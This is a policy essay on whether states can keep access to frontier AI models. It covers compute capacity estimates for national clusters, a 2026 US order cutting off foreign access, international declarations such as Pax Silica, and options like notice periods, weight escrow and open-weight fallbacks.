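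Losing access to a model developer would affect people who use its hosted models. If OpenAI closed its Emirati accounts, the UAE would still have open-weight models published by its own institutes, such as Falcon and K2 Think. K2 Think's developers started from a model by China's Alibaba, a few months after the UAE had promised to cut AI ties with China. India would have Sarvam's models, and the EU would have those of Mistral, which is based in a member state. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and develops some of the world's best models, but the weights belong to an American company, so DeepMind's location would not help British officials who lost access to Gemini.

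### How many people could Isambard-AI serve?

Losing hosted access would matter less if a public machine could take over with an open-weight model. Isambard-AI is a good test case, since its size and operator are known. AI models read and write text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word, and a cluster's daily output is

tokens per day = chips × tokens per second per chip × 86,400 × share of time in use.

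For the speed, take the open-weight model Kimi K2. In July 2025 the Mooncake team, which develops software for running large models, reported that 128 Nvidia H200 chips running it wrote 288,000 tokens a second, or 2,250 per chip. Assume that Isambard-AI's chips are as fast, that later Kimi K2 versions run at the same speed, that all 5,448 chips do nothing else, and that they are busy half the time, because a single country's users mostly sleep at the same hours. Then

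5,448 × 2,250 × 86,400 × 0.5 ≈ 530 billion tokens a day.

Suppose a user asks 20 questions a day and each answer takes 1,000 tokens, including the model's intermediate reasoning. At 20,000 tokens per person, the machine could serve about 26 million people, more than a third of Britain's population. An AI agent that works on its own for hours uses far more. At a million tokens a day per user, the machine could serve 530,000 people, close to the size of the British civil service.

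These figures are probably too high. Isambard-AI's chips have less memory than the H200, so each can handle fewer conversations at once, and the test kept the chips fuller than real users would. Agents also read much more than they write, and reading takes chip time. DeepSeek reported that, while serving real users, it produced 168 billion tokens in one day in early 2025 on an average of about 227 eight-chip servers. That is roughly 1,070 tokens a second per chip, a little under half the test speed. At that rate, Isambard-AI could serve about 12 million people with a chatbot or 250,000 with agents.

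Even the lower estimate is large, and most middle-income countries could obtain a cluster of this size. A government that fell back on it would have to use open-weight models, which trail the frontier by a few months, and would lose all the research the cluster was doing before.

### How long would it take to train a frontier model?

Training is much harder. With the same assumptions as for State N's cluster, Isambard-AI manages

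5,448 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10^18 calculations a second,

and would need about seven years to match Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 calculations). The same sum for the other sites gives:

| Machine | Chips, in H100-equivalents | Time to match Grok 4's training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | About 7 years |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | About 20 months |
| Large gigafactory, first phase | 40,000 | About a year |
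| Large gigafactory, second phase | 100,000 | About 5 months |
| Stargate UAE's first 200 MW | About 250,000 | About 2 months |

The last line assumes that GB300 racks fill the 200 megawatts and that each chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s. India's 38,000 chips would in theory need about a year, but they are of several makes and spread across six cities, so they could hardly train one model together.

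The training times for the European sites assume that one model uses the whole machine. The public will have bought perhaps a third of a gigafactory's time, so a one-year training run would take three years. If a large gigafactory opened in late 2028 and used every chip for one training run, it would match Grok 4 in late 2029, four years after xAI released it. The Emirati site is the only one of these sites that could train a frontier model quickly, and OpenAI, as one of its operators, will have more say than the UAE in whether it does.

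### Which promises each strategy keeps

The UAE's strategy is the best of the four for growth and, while relations with Washington are good, for access to the strongest models. It protects data least, because American operators can access data on the machines and must comply with American warrants. Continuity of service depends on export licences and, since March, on air defences.

The EU's present machines give it good control over its data, since European public staff run them on European soil and no foreign parent company can give those staff orders. So far they do little to keep public services running, because supercomputers queue jobs and close for maintenance, whereas a hospital can need an answer at any hour. The gigafactories should be better at this, since between 40% and 50% of the computing time that the public sector buys in the first phase will go to ready-to-use services, including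 models that public administrations can use without their own AI engineers. The specifications allow those models to be open-source or commercial, and the developer of a commercial model could still withdraw it after public bodies had come to rely on it.

India's strategy delivers the promised growth to the extent that start-ups use the cheap chips, and so far they have been slow to do so. Founders and researchers who spoke to Business Standard doubted that subsidised compute alone would close the capability gap. The models are a more lasting benefit because Sarvam has published the weights of its two large ones. A state government that builds a service on them in Tamil or Marathi can move it to another provider, or keep running it if Sarvam is sold.

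Britain's public supercomputers are for science, and its private sites are meant to bring economic growth. Neither guarantees that public services would keep their AI if an American company or the American government withdrew it. Isambard-AI is large enough to act as a reserve for much of the civil service, and the University of Bristol's staff could run it without a foreign operator. But the science ministry allocates the machine's time to researchers and start-ups, and has announced no plan for switching it to public services in an emergency. Such a plan would need stored copies of good open-weight models, a login system that doesn't depend on a foreign cloud, and a rule for deciding whose research to stop first.

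## Whether assured access can take the place of control

A reserve of that kind costs money, and a government may doubt that it needs one. Most countries rely on foreign aircraft, imported medicines and American payment cards, and few people think they should make all of these at home. Perhaps a state needs only dependable access to AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, came close to this view a few days after the June order cut foreigners off from Fable 5, when he said in a Dublin speech that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" (Chan 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*).

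Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. No state controls the whole chain, from the machines that make chips to the models.
2. Suppliers lose when they cut customers off.
3. Contracts and treaties can make that loss bigger.
4. So managed dependence is enough: a state can rely on foreign suppliers if the terms make a cut-off unlikely.

The comparisons with aircraft, medicines and payment cards give this argument less support than they seem to, because foreign companies or governments have cut off supplies of all three in recent years. In March 2022 Boeing and Airbus stopped sending parts to Russian airlines, which kept most of their jets flying with spares from grounded planes and third countries. Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian business the same month, but Russian cards still worked inside the country because a Russian system had processed domestic payments since 2015.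 In 2021 Italy blocked 250,000 vaccine doses bound for Australia, where a Melbourne factory was about to make the same vaccine.

Each customer got by on something it already had at home, but a ministry that uses a model through hosted access has no such fallback. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) draws a similar contrast between fighter aircraft, which change little after delivery, and hosted models, which the provider can limit or withdraw at any time.

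Complete control of the supply chain is out of reach even for the United States, which needs Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. But controlling one well-chosen part can still be very valuable, as Russia's payment system shows. Dependence is also unequal. American officials took Fable 5 away from the whole world in an evening, and no other government could have imposed anything comparable on the United States in that time.

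### What a cut-off costs the supplier

Developers lose a lot of money when they have to withdraw a model. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, says developers earn back much of the training cost in the few months before competitors catch up (quoted in Willison, 2026). If that period lasts four months and sales are steady, a developer loses 15% of the period's revenue in an eighteen-day shutdown. Ball adds that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world.

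However, in June the developer bore the loss while its home state made the decision. The United States also stood to lose, since foreign customers might look elsewhere, but that loss would come slowly. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment said that no country, including China, was close enough in data centres or chip production to give the administration second thoughts. The order did not last long, but it also cut off American customers, so it's hard to say how much foreign complaints contributed to its end.

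A supplier loses much less by holding back its best model than by stopping service. Chicago Policy Review predicts that the United States will keep widely selling systems below the frontier, while allies get the strongest ones late, in limited versions, or on terms that let Washington withdraw them. Something like this was already happening by July. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), citing CNBC's sources, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners allowed to use their most capable cybersecurity models. The White House called participation voluntary.

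The prospect of lost sales protects a big market fairly well against a total cut-off, but it does little to protect State N from waiting six months for each new model, because the developer keeps collecting fees for the old one.

### What governments have put in writing

The G7 leaders met at Évian-les-Bains in France three days after the June order. At and around the opening dinner, several delegations discussed how to regain access to the models, mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Under the plan, the United States would let "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use advanced American models, according to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Before the order, Anthropic had given organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos.

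The G7 summit produced a promise of closer cooperation on AI but no partner scheme. The G7 has no formal powers (B.T., *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*, 2026), so it couldn't have imposed one. Lutnick's exemption of 26 June used the idea of trusted partners, but the reported beneficiaries were American companies and agencies.

Pax Silica is a larger and more permanent effort. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts seven founding countries and 25 signatories by August 2026. Together with the G7 statement, its three main texts and a November declaration from Paris make up most of what governments have jointly agreed about access:

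| Text | Agreed by | Wording on access to models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 countries, later 25 signatories | They "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology |
| G7 statement, June 2026 | 7 countries | Closer cooperation on risks and opportunities |
| AI Opportunity Partnership, June 2026 | 35 countries or economies | Plans to widen access to compute and develop open and closed models; no promise to keep any model available |
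| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 countries | Mostly about keeping sensitive technology from hostile states |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Governments meeting in Paris | A shared interest in AI that is "widely available to all" |

None of these wordings gives a customer a right it could enforce in court. The Pax Silica promise comes closest, but its text, in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), doesn't define a trusted partner, set a time period or name anyone to hear complaints. The ministry's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* is even vaguer: its signatories "seek", "aspire" and "intend", and their firmest support is for light regulation.

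The Pax Silica promise also failed its first test. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel had signed in December, but the June order covered their citizens like everyone else's. The EU signed on 25 June, when Europeans had been without Fable 5 for thirteen days. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented the signing as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty.

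The later texts don't fix the weaknesses in the promise. The ten governments that signed in San Francisco planned five working groups but left open how they would carry out their commitments, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The Next Web reports that the United States was not among the countries that signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) that week, so the declaration lacks a commitment from the government whose promise would matter most.

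In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean defends the initiative while listing complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. A loose grouping can still be useful, because its officials know whom to phone when something goes wrong, but this does not assure access.

Bilateral deals offer no firmer assurance of access. The joint statement that Japan and the United States signed the day before the first Pax Silica summit welcomes closer economic cooperation but doesn't mention models. Britain and the United States signed their Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum without legal force, in September 2025, and Washington suspended it that December in a trade dispute. No government seems to have published an agreement that guarantees another country access to a named frontier model, let alone its successors.

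### Britain's testers lose their place

Britain should be the easiest country for the United States to trust with a new model. Its AI Security Institute had been testing leading developers' models before release since 2023, under voluntary arrangements. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Britain among the few countries that could evaluate Mythos early, while EU institutions were still asking for access.

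In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations but not to the UK AI Security Institute. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had tested them. An official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems first, that US agencies tested first "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

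Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models two days before the Politico story. The dispute therefore didn't stop British customers from using models on general release. It concerned the period before release, which matters to a security agency because that is when it can find out what attackers will soon be able to do.

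The White House then seems to have reversed its decision. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again give the institute early access. Reuters repeated the story in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), without immediate comment from the administration or the companies. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits the reversal to private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

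Supporters of managed dependence can fairly claim this as a success, since a close ally complained and got its access back within three weeks. But Britain appears to have lost that access because Anthropic complied with a mere request. Washington issued no licence requirement or public rule that Britain could have challenged, and Britain had no published policy to check the request against. The White House finalised its framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

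### Bargaining through chokepoints

A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain that one company or country dominates and that others can't quickly replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the leading AI chips. The Gulf states have energy and capital, which AI companies need in large amounts. A government that controls a chokepoint could threaten to withhold supply if it lost access to models.

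China has shown that such threats can work. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export several rare earths used in strong magnets, and some foreign car factories soon ran short. In late May Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restriction in early July, after China agreed to allow more rare earth exports. China's control of rare earths thus won back its access to foreign software, but China is a rival of the United States with a very large economy and no need of American protection.

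The Netherlands is in a weaker position. A refusal to ship new machines would affect chip production a year or more later, while a model developer can close the ministries' accounts the same evening. The refusal would first hurt ASML's shareholders and its customers in Taiwan and South Korea, who have no part in the dispute. The United States could also retaliate quickly, since ASML makes the machines' light source, a key part, in San Diego. Taiwan has even more to lose. North American customers brought in about 70% of TSMC's revenue in 2024, and Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence.

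Using a chokepoint also encourages the other side to replace it. In July 2025, the month the software dispute ended, the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and to support a new magnet factory. TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona, partly under American pressure. Chicago Policy Review argues that the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the more Washington will want to reproduce its work at home. But replacement can be slow. ASML needed nearly two decades to turn its most advanced technique into a reliable product, so the Dutch position should hold for years.

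A country may gain most from controlling a strategic bottleneck if it never threatens to close it. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, the United States favours allies that control such bottlenecks, so the Netherlands can ask for better treatment without mentioning its lithography machines.

A country that controls no bottleneck has to offer something else in exchange for access. The Philippine government agreed to a large industrial hub in New Clark City as part of Pax Silica, and more than 70 organisations have formed a network against the initiative. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports official estimates that the hub could use up to 90 million litres of water a day, and activists say it would displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. State N might have to make similar concessions and still receive only a promise to "endeavor".

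### Notice, escrow and reciprocal duties

Since the existing texts are weak, a state might try to negotiate stronger protections. Notice periods are the easiest to get. The developer promises to keep serving a model for, say, six months after announcing its withdrawal, which gives ministries time to move their work.

State N could enforce that promise against the developer in court or arbitration and collect damages from any assets the developer has in the country. It couldn't enforce the promise against the home state, whose orders would override it just as they would override AWS's twelve months' notice. The home state would have to make its own promise by treaty, and would surely insist on an exception for emergencies.

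A more realistic treaty would let the home state suspend a model at once, but require it to review the decision within thirty days and leave the previous model running. Even then, State N would need someone to rule on a breach. The World Trade Organization is a poor candidate, because its rules contain a security exception and the United States has kept its appeals body from working since December 2019. Since 2023 the EU has had a law that lets it retaliate against economic coercion, but the law covers foreign measures meant to force a policy choice on Europe, and the June order was not meant to do that.

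In escrow, a third party holds something valuable and hands it over when agreed conditions are met. Software buyers already use it for source code, in case the vendor goes bankrupt. A frontier developer could likewise deposit encrypted weights in State N's data centre and split the key among custodians in three countries, so that any two of them could unlock the model after a wrongful cut-off. A government could not then block the release by giving orders to one custodian.

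The nuclear industry has a working precedent for assured access. The International Atomic Energy Agency owns a store of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, about enough to fill one large reactor. A country that loses its supplier for political reasons can buy from the store if it accepts the agency's inspections. Uranium keeps for decades, but an AI model may fall behind within months, so a store of models would need a new deposit after every release, and the developer or its home state could stop the deposits.

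Escrow would need the least enforcement after the deposit, because the custodians would already have the key and State N would have the files. The home state's best chance to stop it is when it decides whether to license the deposit. American export rules also treat handing over a key much like handing over the protected software, so American custodians would be a bad choice. Developers have a good reason to refuse escrow, because every extra copy gives thieves another place to try. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, said in October that the developers' security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models, according to Butcher.

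Under reciprocal obligations, each side can enforce the bargain without a court by withholding its own part. Chicago Policy Review proposes that allies accept common cybersecurity standards, incident reporting, controls on users and limits on passing the technology on. In return, the United States would tell them what determines their level of access, when it may restrict that access, and how it will protect them from abrupt withdrawal. Of the three protections, this one puts the most direct pressure on the home state, provided that the home state values what the customer offers.

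Turkey's experience with the F-35 fighter shows how much that condition matters. Turkey was a partner in the programme, had paid about $1.4 billion towards its aircraft, and made more than 900 of the parts. The United States still expelled it in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system, and accepted a cost of at least $500 million to move the work elsewhere. State N would have far less to withhold than Turkey did.

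### Those who would not rely on promises

Advocates of domestic capacity, whatever its cost, can argue that promises of access fail when a state needs them most, and that nobody can train engineers or build a data centre during a crisis. BetaKit's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* reports that Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the June order a "massive wake-up call". Cohere would gain if Canada bought from domestic suppliers. Domestic capacity also improves the terms of foreign access, because a customer with a tolerable alternative can refuse a bad offer.

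The weak point is "whatever its cost", because a country that spends ten years' research budget on a model well behind the frontier will still need foreign chips, and its cybersecurity agency will still want the foreign model. Canada's plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative together is more sensible because they would share the cost. The partners would have to rely on one another, but none could cut the others off as easily as Washington can.

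The best argument for integration with American suppliers is that customers get the strongest models now, and that deeper ties give the United States more reasons to keep serving them. America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* recommends more funding for Pax Silica and for a federal programme that promotes AI exports, citing American jobs and security. The stronger guarantees it calls for are meant to keep the technology away from adversaries, and would do nothing for a customer who fears being cut off. Still, most countries will probably choose integration for everyday work, because the alternatives are worse or more expensive. Britain's experience suggests that they should plan for interruptions of a few weeks.

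Supporters of relying on open-weight models can point out that users keep access to a downloaded copy without a treaty or anyone to enforce it. Leicht told Axios that Chinese models are an attractive back-up for some uses, especially when their weights are open, because customers can then use them at relatively little risk. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August adds that open weights help safety because outside researchers can examine the models and find their flaws. The signers have a commercial interest, but their point about scrutiny is fair.

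For routine office work, this is probably the best of the three answers, and the cheapest. It works least well for the healthcare, power and water organisations that were using Mythos to search their systems for vulnerabilities.
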